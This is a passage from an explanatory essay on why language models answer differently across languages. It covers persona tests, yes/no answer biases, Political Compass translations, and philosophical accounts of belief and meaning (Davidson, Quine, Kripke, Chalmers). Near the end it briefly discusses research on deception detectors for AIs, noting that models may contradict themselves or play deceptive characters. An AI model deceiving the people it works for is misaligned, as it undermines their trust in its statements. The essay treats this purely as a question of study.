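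Piper also warns against attributing every difference to culture. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT chose good manners and hard work, which sounds like adaptation to Chinese values. But DeepSeek, asked the same question in Chinese, consistently put tolerance and respect first.

### A native speaker in English

A more direct test is to keep the question in English and tell the model which community to represent. Won and Hu (2026) tried this in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, with 600 questions from an online forum about problems with friends, partners, family and colleagues. They used 12 languages besides English and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

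In one condition, a model read a question in Korean, for example, and answered in Korean. In another, it read the English original and answered in English as a native Korean speaker. The models also had to choose between confrontation (raising the problem directly), redirection (such as seeking a compromise or a mediator) and disengagement (avoiding the person). On average, they chose as follows:

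| | Ordinary English prompt | Prompt in the other language | Native-speaker persona in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The persona reproduced only about a third of the fall in confrontation and a quarter of the rise in redirection. But it preserved some of the differences among languages, since the languages with more confrontation in native-language answers often had more under the persona too.

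The written advice also differed. One person complained that her boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that she hoped he wouldn't hear her feedback as an attack. When given the persona of a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. In general, the persona's advice used warmer words but was less concrete and less helpful for planning what to do.

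Won and Hu tried two other wordings of the persona on a smaller set of questions, and both still produced more confrontation than native-language prompts did. To check whether machine translation of the questions had affected the results, they kept only the translations that best preserved the original meaning. The differences in confrontation and redirection still had the same direction in all 12 languages.

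This is a serious problem for the idea that a Korean prompt simply makes the model play a Korean. If it did, asking for that role in English should have had about the same effect. A persona can work much better when there is a well-known national custom, as it did in Manev's questions about everyday situations. In personal advice, the language seems to affect the answer in ways that the label "native Korean speaker" doesn't.

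This test counts less strongly against the version of the view in which the model adapts to its reader. The persona changed who was supposedly answering, but the person asking still wrote in English. A model that adapts to its reader should therefore stay close to its ordinary English advice, which is roughly what happened. A fairer test would have the user say, in English, that she and her boyfriend live in Seoul.

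*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* stated the user's country, but the prompt language still affected the answers. The models may nevertheless have been adapting to the speaker, because a Korean who writes in Korean may differ from one who writes in English, who may have lived abroad for years. This could explain why using the user's native language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivist values. It doesn't easily explain why the same change moved Gemini's answers away from them, unless the two models make opposite assumptions about people who write in their native language.

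### Does a model that adapts have opinions of its own?

The adaptation view is attractive because it explains the conflicting answers without attributing inconsistent beliefs to the model. The model's opinion stays the same, and only the way it addresses people changes. But if a model gave every reader the opinion that people like them tend to hold, it would be hard to say what its own opinion was. It may contain a great deal of information about its readers' opinions and have none of its own.

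One reply is that no model in these studies adapts every answer to the speaker it expects. In all eight languages, all seven models that Labat and colleagues analysed rejected favouring men for jobs. In every language, the three chatbots Piper tested told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault. The opinions that Weeber and colleagues trained into two models in English also appeared in the other languages. Answers that stay the same across languages are good candidates for the model's own opinions.

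People get many of their firmest opinions from parents and teachers who rewarded them for agreeing, and the opinions are still theirs. The same could be true of a model, even if, as a critic could say, these answers also suit the developers and raters who rewarded them. It matters more whether the model keeps an answer when someone rewords the question or argues with it, and whether it acts on the answer in other tasks. Giving the same reply in eight languages is some evidence of a belief, but a fixed reply to a familiar survey question could also be a reflex.

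The critic has a better case on questions like whether work should come before spare time. If a model's answer depends on the language and it has no underlying preference, it may have no opinion, just as many people have none until a pollster asks them. The adaptation view could still explain why the answers differ, but the model would have no opinion that stayed the same across languages.

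## The view that the difference lies in the question and the way of answering

A model could have the same opinion in every language, mean the same thing by its words and expect the same reader, and still say "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese. The two languages may use "yes" and "no" differently, the model may have a habit of favoring certain answers in one of them, or the translation may be faulty. If so, the difference comes from how researchers ask the question or read the reply, and better methods should remove it.

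### How the same judgment produces a different "yes"

Suppose Finn lied to a friend, and someone who disapproves is asked, "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" In English, they can answer either "yes" or "no" and mean that they don't agree. In Japanese, they would normally answer *hai* ("yes"), meaning "yes, I don't agree". German and French have an extra word for contradicting a negative, so someone who does agree with Finn would say *doch* or *si*.

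Linguists distinguish two main systems for answering negative questions. In a polarity system, "yes" affirms the positive sentence, "I agree", while in a truth system it confirms the question's negative suggestion, "I don't agree". English usually counts as a polarity language and Japanese as a truth language, although speakers of both vary. A researcher who counts every "yes" as agreement could record opposite opinions for an English speaker and a Japanese speaker who both disapprove of Finn.

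*Same Judgment, Different Yes* tested eight models for this effect, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The researchers collected 1.1 million replies about short moral stories in six languages, with up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese and 45 in Korean and French. They varied the form of the question ("Was what Finn did wrong?" or "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") and the required form of the answer, which was either a free sentence, a sentence starting with "yes" or "no", or a letter standing for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

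Each question came in two opposite wordings, one naming "wrong" and the other "right", for example. Let *q<sub>p</sub>* be the share of clear replies that call the act wrong when the question asks whether it was wrong, and *q<sub>np</sub>* the share that call it wrong when the question asks whether it was right. The model's judgment *s* and its *keying bias* *b* are then

*s* = (*q<sub>p</sub>* + *q<sub>np</sub>*) / 2 and *b* = (*q<sub>p</sub>* − *q<sub>np</sub>*) / 2

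A negative *b* means that the model leans towards "no". Here is an invented example:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| "Was it wrong?": share answering "yes" | 65% | 50% |
| "Was it right?": share answering "no" | 75% | 90% |
| Judgment *s* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Keying bias *b* | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The model makes the same judgment in both languages but leans more towards "no" in Japanese. Researchers who asked only whether the act was wrong would therefore find the model 15 points less critical in Japanese, while those who asked only whether it was right would find it 15 points more critical.

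### Reading the same reply twice

The researchers interpreted the same replies in two ways to see how much the opening word could mislead. They first used a fixed rule based only on the first word, which assumed a polarity system. They then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge what the whole sentence said. Native readers agreed with its judgments on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages. The researchers scored every story both ways and correlated the two sets of scores for each of the 48 combinations of model and language.

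The median correlation was 0.99 for plain questions but only 0.67 for negative ones. The two readings gave opposite judgments on 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. The full sentences still matched the models' unrestricted answers, with a median correlation of 0.94. The models' judgments had mostly stayed the same, but the rule had misclassified their opening words.

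No single rule for each language would fix this, because the convention also depends on the type of negative question. These are the shares of replies that followed a polarity system, averaged over the eight models:

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree with it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| French | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| German | 97% | 58% | 59% |
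| Chinese | 96% | 21% | 47% |
| Japanese | 80% | not tested | 42% |
| Korean | 77% | 41% | 42% |

Even in English, the models mostly followed the truth system after "Do you not agree?" After the Japanese for "Do you not oppose?", Claude Opus 5 and Qwen favoured the polarity system, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral favoured the truth system.

### Habits in plain questions

Researchers can avoid negative questions, but in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain ones. The average keying bias was −0.11, so switching between opposite wordings changed the measured share by 22 points on average. Averaged over languages, the bias ranged from −0.05 for two OpenAI models to −0.19 for Qwen. More than half of the variation in bias was specific to particular combinations of model and language, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting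 one standard amount for Japanese or one for Qwen.

When the models chose between lettered statements, they also slightly preferred the one listed second and the one that repeated the question's word. Reversing the order corrects for the effect of position but not for that of the repeated word.

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to do the same and found a lean towards "no" instead, at least in English. Five models classified legal texts, first by choosing between two options such as "valid" and "void", then by answering a yes/no question such as "Is this clause valid?" The table shows how often two of the models chose the second option, and then how often they said "no", which meant the same thing:

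| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14% → 41% | 37% → 63% |
| German | 41% → 95% | 83% → 63% |
| Polish | 55% → 39% | 57% → 69% |

In English, all five models gave the negative answer more often in the yes/no format. Four of them also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then meant the opposite. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The languages aren't strictly comparable, because each had its own texts, and each type of question had only one wording. But the texts within each language were the same, and changing the format alone moved these two models' answers by 12 to 54 points.

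Asking each question in two opposite ways won't reveal every bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gave ten recent models moral dilemmas in English and separately measured their bias toward a word, toward a position in the list, and toward endorsing whatever the question proposed. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and almost none toward endorsing or rejecting the proposal.

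GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost neutral on yes/no questions, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing the proposal. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" had been cancelling this out. If the bias towards "no" were weaker in another language, the model could look neutral in English and strongly inclined to agree in that language.

Huang also offers a formula that shows when such habits matter. Let *θ* be the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, *m* the strength of the habit and *w* how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. The probability of endorsing one side is

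*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*w*))

with a plus when the habit favours that side and a minus when it doesn't. Suppose *m* and *w* are both 0.1. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), the habit changes the probability from 27% to 73%. If it has a clear opinion (*θ* = 0.5), the change is only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A small habit can therefore reverse the usual answer to a close question, but it takes a very strong one to turn a firm "yes" in English into a firm "no" in Japanese.

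### Is it recognisably the same model in every language?

If the differences are mostly habit, a model's judgments in one language should resemble its judgments in another more than they resemble other models' judgments. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* compared each combination of model and language with the 47 others. When the models picked lettered statements, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, against about five expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases. One possible reason is that free sentences left less detail to identify a model by, since they gave all-or-nothing scores for 81% of stories, compared with 49% for lettered statements.

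These figures support the habit view less than they seem to. Before comparing the scores, the researchers subtracted the average score for each story in each language, to focus on what was distinctive about each model. That also removes any language effect shared by all eight models, such as a concept shift they had all learned in the Japanese word for "wrong". Without the subtraction, the counts were 25 for lettered statements and 12 for free sentences. So models have recognisable moral judgments across languages, but the language may still affect those judgments.

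The remaining effect was small for these stories. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's score for the same story differed between languages by an average of 0.10 with lettered statements and 0.07 with free sentences. Changing only the form of the question within one language typically moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.07. However, every model condemned the clear wrongs in every language, so these stories leave less room for differences than contested political questions would.

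### The Political Compass in three languages

Answers to political questionnaires depend on the translation as well as on the models' answering habits. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, in its official English, Spanish and French versions. The models chose one of four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers submitted each statement in a separate conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran the whole test four times in each language.

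The test places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. These are the changes from each model's English position, with positive numbers meaning further right or more authoritarian:

| Model | Spanish, economic | Spanish, social | French, economic | French, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13† | +0.64 | +4.78† | +4.18† |
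| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.46† | −0.94 | −2.41† |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −0.58 | −1.72† | −0.83† |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | −0.41 | +0.31 | −0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72† | −1.21† | −1.31 | −2.04† |

The dagger marks robust changes, which nearly always kept their direction when the researchers recalculated them from random selections of the statements. The larger changes are also unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

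Changing the language did not shift the models in a common direction. In French, GPT-3.5 moved far to the right and became more authoritarian, while the newer OpenAI models moved the other way. Apart from GPT-3.5 in French, every model stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart in every language.

The order of the models changed much more. The five models form ten pairs on each axis, and four or five of those pairs switched order between English and either of the other languages, about as many as would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated. But some models were nearly tied in English. The three OpenAI models, for example, were within 0.07 of one another on the economic axis. All four economic reversals in Spanish involved Mistral Large, which moved from furthest right of the five to furthest left.

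### New translations of the same statements

A faulty translation could cause changes like these. To check, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. The new Spanish differed from the official wording in 55 of the 62 statements, yet the results were similar. Of the 13 original robust changes, including those between Spanish and French, 12 remained robust in the same direction. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the economic left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 to 1.19.

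They also checked all 62 official Spanish statements for changes of meaning before looking at any answers, and flagged ten. Those ten, 16% of the statements, accounted for 17% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so they mattered only slightly more than the rest. Leaving them out didn't change the direction of any robust result.

This makes translators' mistakes an unlikely explanation for most of the differences, but it is much weaker evidence against concept shift. If a French word is the closest equivalent of an English one but applies to different things, two independent translators will probably both choose it, and the second translation will repeat the shift.

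Translation may cause little trouble for questions with precise answers. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) used 19 physics questions that GPT-4o and o1 had always answered correctly in English. After the questions were translated into 53 languages, 18 of 1,007 answers were wrong. Some errors came from changes to the answer options, and others could be due to chance or weaker problem-solving in the new language.

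### Rewording the questions, and a different questionnaire

The results depended more on wording than the new translations suggest. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements in all three languages by translating them into German and back. Many of the French results still held up. For example, GPT-4o's move in the libertarian direction was 2.41 with the official French, 2.00 with the new translation and 2.42 after rewording.

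The Spanish results changed more. GPT-3.5's move to the right on the economic axis disappeared, and the other four models now had robust moves to the left, where only Mistral Large had one before. Part of the reason is that the English answers had changed. Rewording the English statements moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, about as far as many of the apparent effects of language. (The researchers collected the original and reworded answers at different times, so wording may not be the only cause.)

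Models also answered differently in different languages on another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but the pattern was not the same. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the left in Spanish on economic questions, whereas only Mistral Large had done so on the official Political Compass. GPT-3.5 did not repeat its move to the right. Weeber and colleagues had found hardly any overall difference between languages using voting-advice statements. A claim that a model is "more left-wing in Spanish" should therefore name the questionnaire and its wording, and it needs support from more than one questionnaire and more than one wording.

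### Comparing translation with rewording

If rewording a question in English can change the answer this much, an English rewording is a useful baseline for judging a translation. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used this baseline to test ten small open models on sentences that either fit or contradict a stereotype. In one example, a line about a nurse finishing a night shift is followed by either "She was exhausted from caring for patients" or "He was exhausted from caring for patients". The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Because the model never answers a question, a tendency to answer "no" or choose the second option can't affect the result.

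The average score was 0.536 in English, and all ten models scored lower in each of the seven other languages. Some translations were faulty. For example, the name "Ebony" became the word for the wood. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully kept the contrast between the two sentences. Across all translations, the score fell by 0.020 more than rewording the English could explain, and across the faithful ones alone, by 0.018 more. The second drop is small, but it is half of the models' average lean towards stereotypes in English.

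The scores for individual examples changed much more than the averages. A model's score for an English example correlated at 0.48 with its score for a reworded version, but at only 0.27 with its score for a faithful translation. The translated scores weren't just noise, because scores for the Hindi and Spanish versions correlated at 0.84 and 0.82 with scores for lightly reworded versions in the same language.

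So something beyond wording and obvious mistranslation changes between languages. Kumar can't say whether the models have learned different associations in each language or whether even a faithful translation changes what an example expresses. All ten models read the same translations, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Native speakers didn't check the translations, and they might have found subtler changes in meaning.

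### The language of the questions and the language of the persona

Switching a whole prompt from English to Arabic changes both the question and the description of who is answering. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) changed them separately. They tested JEV, a model from TypeSafe that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 questions about values and work as Saudi and American personas matched by age and gender.

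They compared the gap between the Saudi and American answers with the gap between the two countries in the published scores of the psychologist Geert Hofstede. A figure of 100% means that JEV's gap was as large as Hofstede's in the direction that his scores point:

| | Persona in English | Persona in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Questions in Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

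On average, asking the questions in Arabic narrowed the gap by 29.5 points, while writing the persona in Arabic narrowed it by only 3.9, which could be chance. In English, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones with two statements, that employees should never break an organisation's rules and that nobody should have two bosses. In Arabic, they gave nearly the same answers as the American personas.

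The Arabic questions had a large effect even though the prompt already stated the persona's country. At least for this model, that counts against the version of the adaptation view in which language is only a clue to the country.

It is less clear what the Arabic questions changed. The answer options were in Arabic too, so JEV may have used the scale differently. If it gave fewer strong answers in Arabic, that would affect the measure by bringing all the personas closer together. A constant lean towards one end would largely cancel out, because the measure compares two sets of personas that answered the same questions. The Arabic statements may also have a slightly different meaning, or JEV, which TypeSafe trained mainly on English, may handle them less well. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the cause is Arabic in general or the wording of that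 translation.

### Does removing the habit reveal a belief?

Answering habits and translation explain a good deal, including the conflicting opening words after negative questions and the shifts on the Political Compass that disappear with rewording. They less easily explain GPT-4o's consistent shift in the libertarian direction in French, which persisted through two changes of wording. A fixed tendency to answer "no" also couldn't produce a reversal like the one between the stories about Tom and Ken. The letters and reports that Lim and Röttger collected contained no yes/no answers, but they still differed between English and Chinese.

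Proponents of this view can reply that researchers haven't found every habit yet, and Huang's results make that plausible. But the reply weakens as the tests improve. If the difference remains with new translations, opposite wordings, lettered statements and free sentences, "habit" just means whatever makes the model answer differently.

The judgment score also can't simply be treated as the model's real opinion. Suppose one model always says "yes", whether asked if the act was wrong or if it was right. Another is evenly divided and calls the act wrong half the time under either wording. Both get a judgment score of 0.5, but keying bias is 0.5 for the first model and zero for the second. The score looks like a moderate opinion in both cases, but the first model's answers don't depend on its view of the act. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* therefore presents the two numbers as a practical way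 to divide up the answers, not as pure measures of judgment and bias.

If a model always says "yes" in English and always says "no" in Japanese, averaging its answers to opposite wordings of a question gives 0.5 in both languages. The model then looks consistent, even though its answers give no sign of a judgment in either language. Before concluding that a model has kept one opinion and expressed it differently, researchers need evidence that it has an opinion on the question. One example would be scores that separate clear wrongs from acceptable acts under both wordings.

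## Can belief be separated from meaning at all?

Suppose a model still gives opposite answers about Shinto in English and Japanese after researchers have removed every answer habit they can find and told it who is asking. We would expect exactly these answers whether the model held separate beliefs in the two languages or its concept shifted between them.

### One reply, two unknowns

The American philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of language around this problem, mainly in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). Whether people agree with a sentence depends on what they believe and what the sentence means to them. An interpreter who knows one of these can work out the other from the reply, but an interpreter who knows neither can't work out either from the reply alone. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch, a two-masted boat, sails past and a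 companion calls it a "yawl". He may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, which distinguishes the two kinds of boat, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call ketches.

Davidson compared this with a problem about choices that Frank Ramsey had solved in the 1920s. Someone who takes a bet may think they will probably win, or may just want the prize very much. Ramsey's solution first holds belief fixed by using an event that the person thinks is as likely to happen as not, such as a coin landing heads. Bets on the coin show how much the person values each prize. Once those values are known, bets on other events for the same prizes show how likely the person thinks those events are.

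To interpret language, Davidson proposed holding belief constant while working out meaning. His *principle of charity* is the presumption that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. In his example, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. If German speakers generally accept the sentence when it is raining nearby, and seldom otherwise, it probably means that it is raining. This inference assumes that they can usually tell whether it is raining.

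Charity favours a concept shift in the Shinto case, because that makes both of the model's answers correct. It doesn't always favour one. If a model says in Korean that Marie Curie was born in Paris, an interpreter could make the answer true by taking the Korean word for Paris to mean Warsaw. But the model presumably also says in Korean that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Seine runs through it, and the new translation would make those statements false. More of what the model says is true if the word means Paris and the answer about Curie is a mistake.

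A model that only reads text can't observe the weather, but it can respond to facts set by a short story, as in the stories about Tom and Ken. It's less clear that we should presume a model is mostly right. If Hofweber and colleagues are correct that training only to predict text doesn't aim at truth, charity makes more sense for a chatbot further trained to be truthful than for a model without that training.

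### When more than one translation fits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Willard Van Orman Quine, whose work influenced Davidson's, had made the stronger claim that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The word could mean "rabbit", but also "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing can't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, since the linguist can adjust the translation of "the same" to fit.

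If so, "the model believes in Japanese that Shinto isn't a religion" is true only relative to a translation manual. Under another manual that fits equally well, the model's Japanese answer might agree with its English one.

The rabbit example doesn't quite show this. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage, so switching between those translations wouldn't turn a true sentence into a false one. The manuals that matter for comparing beliefs are those that trade a difference in meaning for a difference in belief. In an invented example, a model rates each tradition from 0 to 10 for how far it involves professing a creed, and answers "yes" to the religion question if the rating reaches a cut-off:

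| | English | Japanese, if the word differs | Japanese, if the beliefs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Buddhism | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Shinto | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Confucianism | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cut-off for "yes" | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The last two columns have the same four answers, "yes" for Christianity and Buddhism and "no" for the others, because raising the cut-off by two points has the same effect as lowering every rating by two. Asking about more traditions wouldn't help tell the two changes apart as long as the shift is the same for every tradition. Asking for the ratings themselves would help, but only if "professing a creed" means the same in both languages.

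Davidson accepted that some choices of this kind are arbitrary but didn't find that alarming. He compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The facts that matter are those that stay the same on every acceptable scale, such as which of two days was warmer. Similarly, Buddhism ranks above Shinto in every column of the table.

### Pierre and the two Londons

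Saul Kripke argued in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) that the trouble remains even when the disputed word is just the name of a city. In his example, Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French, hears lovely things about London and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He now says "London is not pretty" but still stands by "Londres est jolie", because he doesn't realise that *Londres* and *London* are the same place.

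Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke shows that two principles people rely on all the time lead to a contradiction:

- *Disquotation*: if a normal speaker of a language agrees to a sentence sincerely and on reflection, the speaker believes what it states.
- *Translation*: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is true as well.

Disquotation in French gives "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", and translation gives "Pierre believes that London is pretty". Disquotation in English gives "Pierre believes that London is not pretty". Yet Pierre could be a brilliant logician and never find the mistake, because he lacks a piece of information, not a step of reasoning.

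Each way out has its own problem. If Pierre no longer has the French belief, he must have changed his mind, but he insists that he hasn't. Saying that he lacks the English one is also hard to defend. Suppose an electric shock wiped out his French and all his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbours, who do believe that London isn't pretty, and a loss of memory can't have given him a new belief. Denying him both beliefs combines these problems. Granting him both makes him inconsistent, which seems unfair to someone who is only uninformed. Kripke offers no solution, but he notes that every interpretation seems wrong here, whereas in Quine's problem too many seem right.

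Later philosophers disagree about what to give up. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nothing justifies attributing either belief to Pierre. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, considers the translation principle irrelevant because Kripke also gives a version of the puzzle in a single language. In that version, Peter hears about a pianist called Paderewski and later about a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Not realizing that they were the same man, he says that only the pianist had musical talent.

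### Which principle would fail for a model?

When a model gives conflicting answers, the explanations in this debate differ over which of Kripke's principles holds:

| Explanation | Disquotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate beliefs | holds | holds |
| Failed retrieval | fails: the wrong answer is a guess | holds |
| Concept shift | holds | fails: the words apply to different things |
| Adaptation to the speaker | fails: the answer suits the reader | holds |
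| Answer habit | fails: the reply doesn't depend on the content | holds |
| Faulty translation | holds | fails: the question has changed |

Disquotation is the shakier principle for a model. Kripke restricts it to normal speakers who are sincere and have reflected, to exclude lying, acting, irony and slips. These conditions are hard to check in a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in research on lying. It argues that a model which contradicts something it said in another context may not be lying, because the new prompt may have changed what it believes. A model playing a deceptive character may also not intend to deceive anyone. A Japanese prompt raises the same uncertainty, since it could change the model's belief, its role or only its wording.

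Kripke also gives a stronger version of disquotation, on which a speaker who isn't disposed to agree with a sentence doesn't believe it, unless the speaker is holding back. This version can't hold for models if the retrieval view is right, because on that view models have beliefs that they fail to state.

Translation usually preserves the meaning of names, but it is less reliable for general terms. Kripke thinks that someone who had learned English and French separately could work out, with enough reflection, that *doctor* and *médecin* apply to the same people. The puzzle arises with names and with natural kinds such as rabbits, where the person may wonder whether *lapin* refers to a different animal that looks similar. Pierre's case is therefore more useful for understanding conflicting answers about Curie's birthplace than about Shinto.

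One way to avoid the question is to use the term "stated belief" and report only what the model says in each language. Kripke anticipated this approach. He grants that one can describe all the relevant facts about Pierre without saying whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, but denies that this answers the question. Such a description is still enough for many purposes that don't require a theory of belief, such as finding out where Curie was born.

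### A Pierre who can translate

A chatbot usually lacks Pierre's excuse, because it can translate *Londres* as "London". In Kripke's own variation on the story, Pierre says in French that if New York is pretty, so is London. Once he also says in English that London isn't pretty, he seems to believe both premises of a simple argument that New York isn't pretty. He can't draw that conclusion, because for all he knows the premises are about different cities. A chatbot given both sentences in one conversation should have no trouble drawing it.

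But a model that can translate a name may not use that ability when it answers a question. It can get Curie's birthplace wrong in Korean without ever comparing her Korean name with her Polish one. And with rare names, a model may really be like Pierre, who doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing. The models that Ai and colleagues tested often treated a Tamil name in an English sentence as if they didn't recognise it.

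As with the know-how cases, pointing out the conflict would show whether the model connects the two answers. If it can translate both names and still gives both birthplaces, not knowing the translation can't explain the conflict. But this shows what the model does when it is given both sentences, which isn't necessarily what it believed when it was given only one.

### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a more practical way to find out whether two speakers disagree about the world or only about words. It starts with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can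 disagree only about what the phrase means.

People often can't define their words this clearly, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which the two sides still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute isn't purely about words. If there isn't, it probably is.

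Chalmers counts a sentence as part of the dispute if reasonable people who agreed on whether it was true would also agree on the original question. He excludes sentences that would bring about this agreement only by settling what the word means.

Suppose a model says in English that the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which ended the shogun's rule in Japan, was a revolution. In Japanese it says that it wasn't a *kakumei*, the usual translation of "revolution". Researchers then bar both words and ask in both languages whether the shogun lost power, whether the emperor's family kept the throne, whether the samurai lost their privileges, and whether ordinary people drove the change.

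If the answers match, the conflict probably comes from the words, perhaps because *kakumei* suggests the fall of a dynasty. Researchers could check this by replacing the barred word with two descriptions, "the overthrow of a political order" and "the overthrow of a dynasty". A model with a concept shift should answer in both languages that the first description fits 1868 and the second does not.

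But if the model says in English that ordinary people drove the change and in Japanese that they didn't, its answers disagree about history. Researchers can test whether this disagreement explains the conflict over "revolution" and *kakumei* by telling the model whether ordinary people drove the change. If the model uses both words when told they did and rejects both when told they didn't, the disagreement about history was probably the source. If the answers still conflict, the words may also differ in meaning. Chalmers allows for disputes that are only partly verbal.

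The test has a weakness that Davidson would recognise, because the replacement words need translating too. "Ordinary people" or "drive" could shift in meaning just as "revolution" did. Researchers can bar those words and repeat the test, but they can't bar every word. Matching answers are also less conclusive than conflicting ones, because researchers may not have asked the question that would reveal a disagreement.

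Some words may have no substitutes. Suppose a model calls a lie wrong in English but not in German. If researchers bar "wrong", "bad", "ought" and every related word, its answers in the two languages may agree on all the remaining facts. That wouldn't show that the conflict was verbal, because there may be no words left to express a moral disagreement. Chalmers calls this *vocabulary exhaustion*. He thinks it happens only with especially basic concepts, but many studies of models use moral questions, which are likely to involve such concepts.

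### Whose belief is it?

All of this assumes that one believer gives both answers. But a model normally answers in English and in Japanese in separate conversations, neither of which has access to the other. If each conversation is a separate believer, the conflict is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. The conflict may be a real inconsistency, or a case of fragmented belief, if the believer is the set of weights behind both conversations.

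Smolin and Wilder tested how much belief varies between conversations, or *instances*, with the same model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases, such as how likely it was that a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. Each model wrote five pieces of reasoning per case. For each piece, the researchers asked the model for a probability several times, starting from that same reasoning each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

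A model's replies were also easier to predict from its other replies, sometimes much easier, when all of them followed the same reasoning. But replies that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict replies that followed another. So what the model believes about a case seems to depend partly on its weights and partly on the individual conversation.

If half the variation in a model's replies comes from the reasoning before them, two replies that follow different reasoning will differ twice as much, in average squared difference, as two that follow the same reasoning. An English and a Japanese conversation always contain different reasoning, so their replies would differ by this larger amount even if language had no effect. Repeating only the final question doesn't solve the problem, because the reasoning before it stays the same. Researchers need many fresh conversations in each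 language before they can attribute a difference to the language, and thus to something in the weights.

### If no fact settles it

A sceptic could argue that there is perhaps no fact about what the model believes about Shinto, because every reply fits several combinations of belief and meaning, and the believer could be the weights, a conversation or a character. Smith and colleagues come close to this view when they call claims about a model's beliefs and goals "in the best case difficult and in the worst case possibly underdetermined". Hofweber and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Tracks in the snow can show someone which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about animals, and a model's answers might be informative in the same way.

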